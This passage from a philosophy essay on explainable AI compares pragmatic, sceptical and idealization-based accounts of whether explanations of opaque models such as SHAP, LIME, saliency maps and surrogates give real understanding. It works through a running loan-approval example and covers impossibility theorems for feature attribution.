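Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, agree with Achinstein that explaining is a communicative act whose characteristic function is to give an audience understanding. People can use explanations to mislead, but only because audiences expect explanations to inform them, just as lies work only because people usually expect the truth. Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to a particular explainer, audience and conversational context. A phenomenon is explainable to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that enables them to draw the inferences about it that they need for the purposes salient in that context.

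The definition relies on an inferential account of understanding, in which understanding something means being able to draw the relevant inferences about it. Nyrup and Robinson imagine someone who has learned from a textbook that hard disks store programs and that overheating breaks components. If he can't work out that his computer may have stopped because its hard disk broke, or that he should keep the next one cool, we would hesitate to say that he understands computers. Henk de Regt holds a related view about science, that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski emphasise counterfactual inferences. On their view, a person understands an outcome to the extent that she can say correctly how it would have differed if things had been different.

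Such a person should be able to pass a what-if test, in which we change the inputs and ask her to predict the output. Here are four questions about our applicant, who has an income of 38, a debt ratio of 0.45 and no guarantor. Someone who has read only B will expect approval whenever the applicant's income is at least 40.

| Changed application | What the bank would do | What a reader of B expects | What a reader of C expects |
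|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45, debt ratio 0.45 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Income 45, debt ratio 0.25 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Income 38, debt ratio 0.25 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Original figures, with a guarantor | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

The reader of C gets all four right. The reader of B gets two, which is as many as a reader of A, who has nothing to go on, could expect to get by tossing a coin. So B feels much more informative than A but does no better on this test. The two errors B's reader makes are also serious. She wrongly thinks that a raise alone will get her the loan and that a guarantor won't help.

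Other questions give much the same result for B. An applicant can pass or fail the income test, pass or fail the debt test, and have a guarantor or not, which makes eight kinds of applicant. The reader of B predicts the decision correctly for five of them, the same number as somebody who always says "approve". If we leave out the applicants with guarantors, four kinds remain, and the reader of B is right about three of them, as is somebody who always says "refuse".

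A what-if test can't detect every kind of understanding, because the clerk who has watched thousands of decisions would also get four out of four. To tell him apart from someone who knows the rule, we could ask about changes to the model as well as to the inputs. For example, we could ask what income our applicant would need if the bank dropped its debt test. A reader of C can work out that 40 would be enough. The clerk has never seen the bank use such a rule, so his experience might not help him.

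### The same model for different purposes

Nyrup and Robinson's definition implies that how explainable a model is depends on who the explanation is for and what they need it for. They discuss a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within a year. It was 88% accurate on new data, including data from a second hospital. It is also simple, adding up nine weighted features from brain scans and clinical details such as the patient's age.

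Neuroscientists can easily compare these features with the findings of earlier studies, so the model is highly explainable for the purpose of further research. A doctor deciding whether to use it at a hospital with a different population instead needs to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. The model relies partly on activity in a brain network that also varies with depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and experience of meditation. Nobody knows enough about these influences to say how the model would perform if they were more common among the new patients, so the doctor cannot draw the inference she needs even though she can see all nine weights.

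A simpler example from Nyrup and Robinson distinguishes two things she might not know, what the features in an explanation represent and why they matter. A system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, and we discover that it predicts a jam whenever there is activity in a certain group of pixels. This rule is equally simple whatever the pixels show, but how much we understand depends on what they show. If they are scattered across several cameras, we learn nothing from the rule because we can't connect it with anything we know about traffic. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, we understand a lot, and can even guess how roadworks would affect the predictions. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, we know what they represent but still have no idea why they matter.

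Nyrup and Robinson also list obstacles involving people, such as an explainer who keeps information secret or an audience that doesn't know the technical vocabulary. Some models are too complex to reason about even for an audience that understands every term. Sometimes it is better to build a simpler model or train the users than to explain more.

In most cases, this theory can rule out explanations that merely placate. If A doesn't help the applicant infer anything she couldn't infer before, it isn't a good explanation, even if she is satisfied and has stopped asking. Nyrup and Robinson take the relevant purposes from the conversation in which people discuss whether the model is explainable, which need not be the applicant's conversation with the bank. A regulator who thinks applicants should be able to contest refusals can therefore call A inadequate even if no applicant complains.

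But Nyrup and Robinson deliberately leave a gap in their account. They adapt Kitcher and Salmon's astrology case to a hospital, where an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose that matters is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then information about the stars is a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, and that a doctor who gave relatives nothing else would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. They think it is better to have that ethical argument openly than to hide it in a definition of "explanation".

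This has some merit, but their theory then excludes placation only when people have the right purposes. On their theory, someone who only wants to calm the relatives can placate them and correctly call that a good explanation. The what-if test is stricter because it compares the relatives' predictions with what the system would actually do. If they believe the stars determined the prediction, they will answer wrongly when we ask how a different brain scan would have changed it. We could require every good explanation to help people make correct inferences about the system. Nyrup and Robinson would probably find this too restrictive for some conversations with dying patients, and they may be right. In such cases it seems more natural to say that the doctor was kind than that she explained the prediction.

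### A model of speakers and listeners

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, complain that earlier pragmatic proposals "have largely remained programmatic and informal". They want to calculate how good an explanation is for a given listener, and to answer objectivists like Strevens, who once compared a philosopher's interest in communicative conventions to an astronomer's interest in atmospheric distortion, which she studies only to see the stars more clearly.

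They begin by restricting the relevance relation so that "P because A" is true only if A is an actual cause of P. This rules out the planets and the manager's cat as explanations. It also rules out birth control pills as the reason a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant. Learning about the pills might make this less surprising to somebody who knew very little biology, but the pills didn't cause it.

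Van Fraassen had argued for a looser relation with an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor cites a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner some tall shrubs at the corner. Harding and colleagues reply that all four are citing causes from the same network, and that they choose different ones because they have different listeners. If the doctor had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the internal injuries would be no use.

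The rest of the account describes how people choose and interpret causes. It has three characters.

**The literal listener** believes what he hears and draws no further conclusions from the speaker's choice of words. Let w be a possible situation, meaning a way the causes might be, and let Prior(w) be the probability he gave it beforehand. After he hears a message m, his new probabilities are

P₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × [m is true in w]

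The bracket equals 1 if m is true in w and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so he discards the situations in which m is false and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks why. He knows that she would be tanned if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had visited a tanning salon. Five situations fit what he can see:

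- salon only
- Rome and sun
- Rome and salon, without sun
- sun in Rome and salon, with Alice somewhere else
- Rome, sun and salon

If he considers them equally likely, the probability that it was sunny in Rome is 3/5. Alice now says, "Because I was in Rome." Being in Rome caused her tan only if it was sunny there, which leaves the second and last situations on the list. The probability of sun rises to 1, although she never mentioned the weather. If she had said only "I was in Rome", three situations would have remained and the probability of sun would have been 2/3. So Bob learns from the causal claim that it was sunny, which he couldn't have learned from the bare fact.

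**The speaker** knows the true situation and wants to help the listener act well. Let Reward(a, w) be how well an action a turns out in situation w. The literal listener tends to choose the action with the highest expected reward:

π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β₀ × expected reward of a, given m)

Here π₀(a | m) is the probability that he chooses a, and β₀ measures how reliably he picks the best action. The usefulness of a message is the reward he can then expect in the true situation:

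U(m, w) = Σₐ π₀(a | m) × Reward(a, w)

The speaker prefers useful messages, but also takes into account the cost of producing and understanding them:

P_S(m | w) ∝ exp(β × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)])

The larger β is, the more consistently she chooses the best message.

**The pragmatic listener** thinks about why the speaker chose those words:

P₁(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × P_S(m | w)

This is the literal listener's formula with one change. Instead of asking whether m is true in a situation, he asks how likely the speaker would be to say m in that situation. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves his results:

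Goodness(m, w) = (his expected reward after hearing m) − (his expected reward if he had heard nothing)

In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he thinks Charlie is equally likely to be cross about the lateness alone or about both. When Charlie leaves the room, Alice has time for one short sentence. She says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, so a literal listener would learn nothing. But if Charlie had minded about the birthday, Alice would have mentioned it, since Bob needed to know. So Bob correctly infers that he can apologise for being late and not mention the birthday.

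### What a reader infers from B

The loan applicant is in a position much like Bob's, except that her inference is wrong. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that only her income kept her from getting the loan or that both her income and her debt did. She can concentrate on raising her income, or she can raise it and pay off debt as well. For simplicity, suppose the plan that fits the true situation is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. Before the letter arrives, each plan has an expected reward of 0, so she has no reason to prefer either.

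Then she reads B, which names only her income. B is true in both situations. Her income counts as a cause even where the bank would also have refused her with an income of 45, because Harding and colleagues count both causes when each is enough to produce the outcome. So a literal listener learns nothing from B about her debt.

A pragmatic listener also reasons that a helpful bank would have mentioned her debt if it had mattered. She concludes that debt was no obstacle, raises her income and applies again. But both mattered, so her reward is −1, and the goodness of B is −1 − 0 = −1. Harding and colleagues say that when the goodness of an explanation is negative, it would have been better not to give one. A letter that named both her income and her debt would have scored 1. If she learns nothing from A, then A scores 0, so on these assumptions B, which is true and specific, is worse for her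 than A, which is empty.

Her reasoning assumes that the bank is trying to help her. Harding and colleagues make this assumption explicit: their speaker is "perfectly cooperative", with no ends of her own, and they leave other speakers to future work. The formula for P_S doesn't fit explainers with interests of their own, such as a bank that wants to keep its thresholds secret. People who read such a bank's explanations may still apply the formula for P₁, and be misled even if every sentence they read is true.

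Even a cooperative bank might send B if longer letters were expensive. A reader who knew that the bank had room for only one reason wouldn't conclude anything from its failure to mention debt. But applicants seldom know how a bank chooses what to put in its letters, and they know even less about software. A person used to conversation will be inclined to read a SHAP score of zero for the guarantor as advice that they needn't find one, though nobody decided to give that advice.

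The formal account can also suggest what a bank should tell people when it doesn't know their plans. Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game" for such cases. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome, averaged over the situations that might arise. Suppose each of the three conditions in the loan model holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. Changing whether an applicant has a guarantor changes the decision unless she passes both the income test and the debt test, so it works 3/4 of the time. Changing her income works only if she passes the debt test and has no guarantor, which happens 1/4 of the time. Changing her debt likewise works 1/4 of the time. If the bank could give just one reason, "you had no guarantor" would usually be the most useful, and B doesn't mention it.

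There is some evidence that people choose explanations in roughly this way. Suppose a house burns down only if it has a thatched roof and there is a drought. If droughts are common and thatched roofs are rare, changing the roof will usually make a difference, while changing the weather usually won't, so a speaker should blame the roof. If either factor were enough to start a fire, she should blame the drought. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes, and the usual one when either would be enough. Listeners can also infer how the causes combine from which one a speaker mentions. These findings come from simple cases with a few known causes, so they support the account as a description of ordinary conversation more than as a guide to explaining neural networks.

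Harding and colleagues have accepted one side of Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma, since what causes what doesn't depend on anybody's interests. Part of van Fraassen's view survives this repair, though. B cites a real cause, so to say what is wrong with it we have to mention what the reader already believes and what she is trying to do. This counts against the reply an objectivist could make, that the causes are the whole explanation and suiting it to the reader is only a courtesy.

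Harding and colleagues make two other assumptions that are harder to satisfy for AI models than for suntans. The first is that the listener already knows which factors might matter, and is unsure only about their values and how they are related. But many of the features inside a neural network have no names, and a user has no prior beliefs about them to revise. The second is that the speaker knows exactly what caused the outcome. A bank with a three-part rule knows this, but a company whose model has billions of weights can read them all and still not know which reason to give.

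## The view that explanations of opaque models only placate

A company that can't find a reason in its model's weights can still run a program like LIME and send its customers the output. Sceptics think this does nothing for the customers' understanding. In their view, customers at best stop asking, as they might after the bank's empty reply A, and at worst also come away with a false belief about the model. Sceptics have several arguments for this, which differ in how much they prove. Showing that explanations of opaque models cannot give understanding takes a much stronger argument than showing that they often don't.

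### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that "Explanations must be wrong." The claim is about surrogate models. If a surrogate matched the original model on every input, we could use it instead of the original; otherwise, it is wrong about some inputs.

Suppose we imitate the loan model with a simpler rule that approves everyone with a guarantor and nobody else. This rule matches the model for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. It fails only for people who pass both the income test and the debt test but have no guarantor. Rudin considers a similarly accurate surrogate, one that agrees with its model 90% of the time, and concludes that we can't trust it because a tenth of its explanations are wrong and we don't know which.

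But the bank can often find out by running both models on the same applicant. If they disagree, it knows not to use the surrogate to explain her case. It's harder to catch a surrogate that gives the same output as the original model for a different reason.

Rudin's example of this is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could depend on race even if the program it imitates used only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this may well be what happened. If so, people who relied on the surrogate would fail a what-if test, because they would wrongly expect COMPAS's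 prediction to change if only the defendant's race changed. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

The core of the rationalization objection is that a surrogate can supply a reason that played no part in the model's output, much as people rationalize by giving a respectable reason for something they did for a different reason. Nobody disputes that surrogates work differently from the models they imitate, or that their outputs sometimes differ. But the objection also assumes that a surrogate with these defects can't give much understanding, and philosophers who think scientists learn from useful falsehoods reject that assumption.

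The dilemma also leaves out some explanations. A surrogate makes a prediction for every input, so it must be either perfect or wrong somewhere, whereas "You would have been approved with a guarantor" is a true claim about one input. Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much, and shows heat maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". The complaint is fair for heat maps, but a short answer can omit most of the model and still contain what the applicant needs. So the dilemma shows that every surrogate will misrepresent its model somewhere, but it doesn't show that explanations of opaque models can't give understanding.

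Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read in the first place, at least when the stakes are high. Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features such as age or income, though many engineers believe it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

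This remedy is good where it's available, but a list of three rules can't replace a chatbot. Even for images, Rudin claims only that engineers can make models readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

A readable model avoids the risk of a wrong surrogate, but people can still fail to understand the model itself. Many researchers count logistic regression as readable because it adds up weighted features. But the sum gives the logarithm of the odds, so a feature with a weight of 1 might raise one applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 73% and another's from 95% to 98%. A customer who saw only the weight would probably not guess this. Other additive models have millions of features, too many for a person to take in.

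### A second model's reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023) turn the rationalization objection into a legal complaint in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. Lawmakers want people to get the real reasons for decisions about them. A proposed Canadian law, for example, would have required companies to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen argue that the usual methods can't be relied on to supply these.

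Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that trains a model, f, to choose students by their grades and test scores. If f is too complicated to read, the school fits a surrogate, h. A rejected applicant asks why f rejected her, and the school answers with the weights in h. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

They also point out how much of the answer depends on whoever sets up the software. LIME chooses the h that minimises

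L(f, h, π) + Ω(h)

Here L measures how badly h imitates f near the applicant, π determines which altered inputs count as near her, and Ω penalizes complexity. Someone has to choose all three, as well as the kinds of model h may be, and mathematics doesn't settle these choices. Two engineers could therefore give the same applicant different reasons without either making a mistake.

Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations are a poor guide to what the applicant should do next, and that she can't learn from them whether she is right to resent the decision. Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2025, compares the applicant to someone whose date is late for a film. A person who hears only a plausible reason for the delay doesn't know whether to buy snacks or go home. Price adds that rejected applicants who compare their letters may discover that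 the letters imply different rules.

Babic and Cohen object that these explanations are insincere, aren't unique, and are produced by software after the fact. Only the insincerity seems serious in itself. Historians explain wars after the fact, and a refusal can have several true explanations at once, as when C lists two ways to get the loan. Nor do the explanations have to be insincere. If the school finds a counterfactual by changing the applicant's grades and running f again, it doesn't need h. So Babic and Cohen give lawmakers a good reason not to accept any output of an explanation program as "the reasons", but they don't show that the reasons can't be found. We need to know whether a given method's explanations depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

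### Pictures that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular explanations of image classifiers hardly depend on the model. They tested heat maps from several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change completely. The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized.

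In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that networks could only memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if they had recognised it. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model, produced very similar pictures.

Some other results were harder to interpret. With a method called integrated gradients, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the classification, but a viewer could still make out the shape of the bird in the photograph. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews these experiments and reports that only two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, fully passed.

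The sceptics are right about the methods that failed. If a picture would look the same whatever the network had learned, nobody can use it to understand what the network learned. But the same experiments let engineers discard those methods and keep the others. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the model and still not help anyone predict what the model will do.

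### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most common attribution methods. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline (the cases used for comparison).
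- The method is linear. If the model merely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each score depends only on that feature's contribution.
- The features vary continuously, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, roughly one that contains every function made of a few straight pieces. Even fairly small neural networks can represent such functions.

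An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose a bank calculates a credit score from income alone, and we compare an applicant who earns 38,000 with a customer who earns 50,000. The applicant scores 0.3 and the customer 0.5. By completeness, the attribution for income must be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. In one model, the score rises steadily between the two incomes. In another, it falls to 0.2 at an income of 42,000 and then climbs to 0.5. The applicant's attribution is the same for both models, but if she earned another 2,000, her score would rise to 0.33 under the first and fall to 0.25 under the second.

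Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist under their conditions. Pick any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, and any attribution for the feature. The class contains a model that behaves in the first way and gets that attribution, and another that behaves in the second way and gets it too. So if a user tries to tell rising models from falling ones by their attributions alone, then whatever method she uses,

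(worst-case chance of recognising a rising model) + (worst-case chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1

She can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. An attribution of zero also doesn't show that a feature has no effect, although Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero that way.

A worst case may be very rare, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but no method did on the images.

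If understanding an output involves knowing how it would have differed with other inputs, as Nyrup and Robinson's inferential account suggests, then understanding a model is closely connected to being able to guess its behaviour, even if the two aren't the same. The theorem concerns the questions in a what-if test. If the applicant can't answer them any better after seeing her attributions, she doesn't understand the refusal any better in this sense, however satisfying she finds the chart.

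Her attribution of −0.2 still correctly answers a different question, namely why she scored 0.3 when the other customer scored 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes several questions that Shapley values can answer. One is how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to its baseline value, and another is how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. The paper recommends that researchers always specify which question their values answer. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't tell the applicant what a small raise would do.

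Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to decide what we want to know and then run the model many times to find out. For example, they estimate that if a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The bank needs far fewer runs to tell one applicant how a particular raise would affect the model's output.

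### What researchers have proved since

Later work has extended the theorem to other methods and shown how to avoid its conclusion. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models a user considers possible. Seeing one output rules out some of these, and an explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but completely uninformative, and the same can fairly be said of A.

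They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model might be a decision tree of any depth, where depth is the maximum number of tests the tree can apply to an input before giving an answer. This holds even if the model just adds up a separate tree for each feature, which ought to be the ideal case for SHAP. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth, and gradients become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast they can change from one input to the next.

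Günther and colleagues take this to support their conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. They use "simple" broadly, so the conjecture supports Rudin less than it may seem to. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to read, yet SHAP explanations of it are informative. But an explanation only has to rule out a little to count as informative.

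Some explanations remain informative even without a limit on the model's complexity. An anchor is a rule that covers a person's case and others like it, such as "the bank refuses everyone who earns less than 40 and has no guarantor", which has no exceptions in the loan model. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, but one with even a few exceptions isn't. It is hard to show that a rule has no exceptions when the model is too complicated to read.

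Counterfactuals show that an explanation can be uninformative in this technical sense and still be very useful. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, this tells her nothing about an income of £45,001, and a random sample of other inputs will almost certainly not include exactly £45,000. But she doesn't need to predict the model's decisions on a random sample, because she can earn £45,000 and, if nothing else changes, get the loan.

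*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. One accurate model may rely mostly on the first feature and another on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change when engineers retrain it. This matters more to scientists who want to know which features are important in general than to someone who wants to understand the particular model that refused her.

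The theorems prove that certain explanations can't help someone understand how a model behaves if that person has no other information about it. They don't apply to a user who knows enough about the model's limits, or who can run it herself.

### The feeling that ends an inquiry

These limits would do less harm if people noticed when an explanation had taught them nothing. Trout argues that they can't tell this from the feeling of understanding. He attributes that feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that we could have predicted it. Explanations of AI models seem likely to produce hindsight bias, because people usually read them after seeing the output. In Trout's view, scientists should judge an explanation by testing its predictions and largely ignore how it feels.

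Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, thinks this is reasonable advice for science, where a community can keep testing an idea for generations, but not for everyday life. We can't investigate everything thoroughly, so we need a quick way to decide when to stop. Nguyen suggests that we tend to treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop. Someone who can produce that feeling can therefore get us to stop before we notice what is wrong.

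According to Nguyen, the way to create a false sense of understanding is to imitate the experience of real understanding. When we come to understand something, scattered facts suddenly fit together, and afterwards we can easily classify and explain new cases. A conspiracy theory can provide all of this, and its inventor has an advantage over honest inquirers because the theory doesn't have to be right. The imitation works best where mistakes are hard to notice, as in morality, where people may never find out that their theory is bad, whereas engineers with a bad theory of bridges will soon see a bridge fall down.

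Nobody has to intend the deception. Nguyen's other main example is the numerical scores that institutions use to rank people and countries. Institutions often have good administrative reasons for using these scores, but the scores can seem clearer than they are. A chart of SHAP scores has the same appeal, because every feature has a number and the numbers add up exactly, so nothing seems to be missing. The property that the numbers add up exactly is called completeness, and though it is reassuring, it is one of the conditions of the impossibility theorem.

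Nguyen considers it plausible that clarity ends inquiry, but says the hypothesis needs more empirical work. Nie (2024) goes further in *The dark side of clarity*, arguing that the experience of something seeming clear may sometimes compel people to believe it.

Still, an unreliable feeling can be evidence. Nguyen cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who argue that it's often sensible to believe what we find easy to process, as long as most of the claims we meet are true. The feeling of understanding is evidence only if good explanations produce it more often than bad ones do, and experiments on users are needed to find out whether they do. Trout and Nguyen therefore show that people can easily mistake placation for understanding, which leaves open whether explanations can also give them understanding. Their arguments also apply to Rudin's readable models, since a list of three rules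 feels clear even to someone who has misread it.

### Designing explanations to look right

Even if good explanations feel clearer than bad ones, designers can easily remove that difference. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reports that of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 tested whether the explanations were plausible, more than tested any other criterion. Researchers typically ask people to mark the important part of an image, then measure how much the software's highlighting overlaps with it.

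The paper argues that plausibility is a bad target even when the explanations are faithful. People and models reach their answers in different ways, so a human explanation isn't the right standard for the software's. Worse, some wrong predictions will come with convincing explanations, and designing for plausibility will make these cases more common.

Suppose a system reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, and a doctor accepts its answer whenever the explanation looks plausible. At first, 90% of the explanations for right answers look plausible, but only 30% of those for wrong answers do. The doctor accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers she accepts are right. The designers then make the explanations more convincing, so that 95% look plausible whether the answer is right or wrong. Now she accepts 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so 80% are right, which is no better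 than if she accepted every answer.

Defenders of plausibility can reply that people must understand an explanation to learn from it. The paper accepts that plausible explanations can help people understand a model's decisions, but denies that an explanation has to be plausible to be understood. For example, LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheists, which is an absurd reason but easy to understand.

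The paper proposes that explanations should look plausible when the model is right and odd when it is wrong. A doctor who sees the system highlight an empty corner of the scan would then have a reason to reject its answer, even though that explanation would score zero on the usual measure of overlap.

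## The view that useful falsehoods can give real understanding

Teachers use the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount, to explain why a sealed bottle left in the sun may burst. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet students who learn the law seem to understand gases better. So Rudin's complaint that explanations of opaque models must be wrong may be less damaging than it sounds.

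Falsehoods of this kind, which scientists introduce on purpose, are called idealizations. Physicists know roughly how much error this one causes. Suppose we put a mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) in a 25-litre container at 27°C. The ideal gas law predicts a pressure of about one atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules, gives a figure less than half a percent lower. If we squeeze the gas into half a litre, the ideal law predicts 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation 39.

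### How much has to be true

Catherine Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". In a passage Páez quotes, Elgin says that a model only has to be "true enough". It may be approximately true, or wrong in ways that don't matter, or wrong only about cases we don't care about. Whether it is true enough depends on what we want it for. The ideal gas law, for example, is true enough for a party balloon but not for an industrial gas cylinder.

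Moderate factivists, such as Jonathan Kvanvig, require the central claims to be true and allow the peripheral ones to be false, but it is hard to say which are which. Physicists derive the law from the assumption about molecules, so it is hard to call that assumption peripheral. Will Fleisher's *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* gives a harder case, taken from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that haven't. Biologists explain this with a model in which pairs of bats meet repeatedly and do better in the long run by returning favours. The model also has infinitely many bats, which reproduce asexually. These false assumptions ensure that a successful trait always spreads, so they are hardly peripheral. A moderate could reply that biologists believe only that bats benefit from returning favours, which may well be true, and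 don't believe the assumptions.

Most philosophers are stricter about understanding why a particular thing happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, someone who thinks vandals burned down his house doesn't understand why it burned down if faulty wiring caused the fire. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

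These cases differ in what each person would infer. The homeowner will wrongly think that better locks would have saved the house. The engineer will be right about which beams should have been thicker, because the errors in Newton's laws are far too small to matter for bridges. So a falsehood seems harmless when the conclusions people draw from it about the things they care about are still true.

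### Páez's case for surrogate models

Páez gives several reasons why XAI researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation. One is that nobody can give true explanations of opaque models, which is doubtful. But even if engineers can give true explanations, nobody could take in a complete one. People who want to understand the whole network will still need something simpler, which will probably be false in places.

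His other reasons concern the people who use the models. We expect a physics student to master the best explanations in her field eventually, but we don't expect a parole officer to become a computer scientist, so an explanation that suits a model's developers may be useless to him. Whether the officer should trust the model depends on what is at stake as well as on what he knows about it.

Páez thinks the best available route to understanding is a surrogate model of the whole system, such as a small decision tree. It gives objectual understanding because it shows the main features and how they combine, and a user can follow a different branch to see what would have changed the output. It should be as faithful as possible and easy for its users to follow, with its limitations fully disclosed. The first two aims conflict. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a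 study of fake-review detection software, contrasts faithful explanations that nobody can use with friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did.

Páez thinks functional understanding is enough only for low-stakes uses like film recommendations. Someone who changes a few inputs and watches the output can only generalise from a handful of cases. If the model does unexpected harm, its record of accuracy won't help a court decide who is to blame. In his later chapter, Páez also objects to counterfactual explanations of single outputs. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different counterfactual, and there is no principled way to decide which altered version of an applicant is "closest" to the real one. Most methods also change one feature while holding the others fixed, although in real life a raise may come with a move to an expensive city and more debt.

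He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the decisive factor or at predicting the system's advice in new situations. People who saw rules did better, but only at identifying the decisive factor. A surrogate tree is a set of rules, so this result is also awkward for Páez, who thinks understanding a model involves being able to say what it would do in other cases.

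A more basic difficulty is that engineers usually fit a surrogate to a network's inputs and outputs without looking inside, so it is unclear how the surrogate could provide more than functional understanding. Páez himself says that surrogates resemble their targets in function. A tree does add organisation. For the loan model, it would show that debt matters only for applicants who have enough income and no guarantor, which we couldn't learn from a list of separate effects. But it wouldn't show whether the bank's computer checks a series of conditions or adds up weights. And if the bank began to receive unusual applications, a tree fitted to the old ones might fail to match the model, a weakness Páez also finds in functional understanding.

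One of his examples also fits his opponents' case better than his own. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and others built a short list of if-then rules that predicted strokes about as well as a support vector machine, a type of model that is usually opaque. They trained the list on patients' records, not to imitate another model, so it is an example of Rudin's remedy, a readable model that makes the opaque one unnecessary.

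### Success instead of satisfaction

Páez calls his approach pragmatic, but he rejects the theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein, which he thinks lack "any sort of objectivity". He complains that pragmatic theorists tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" without asking how they should use it. For him, understanding is a kind of success. The audience and its purposes determine how much detail a surrogate needs and what people should be able to do with it. Whether they can do it is a matter of fact that others can test. An applicant who is happy with the bank's empty reply A will still fail this test.

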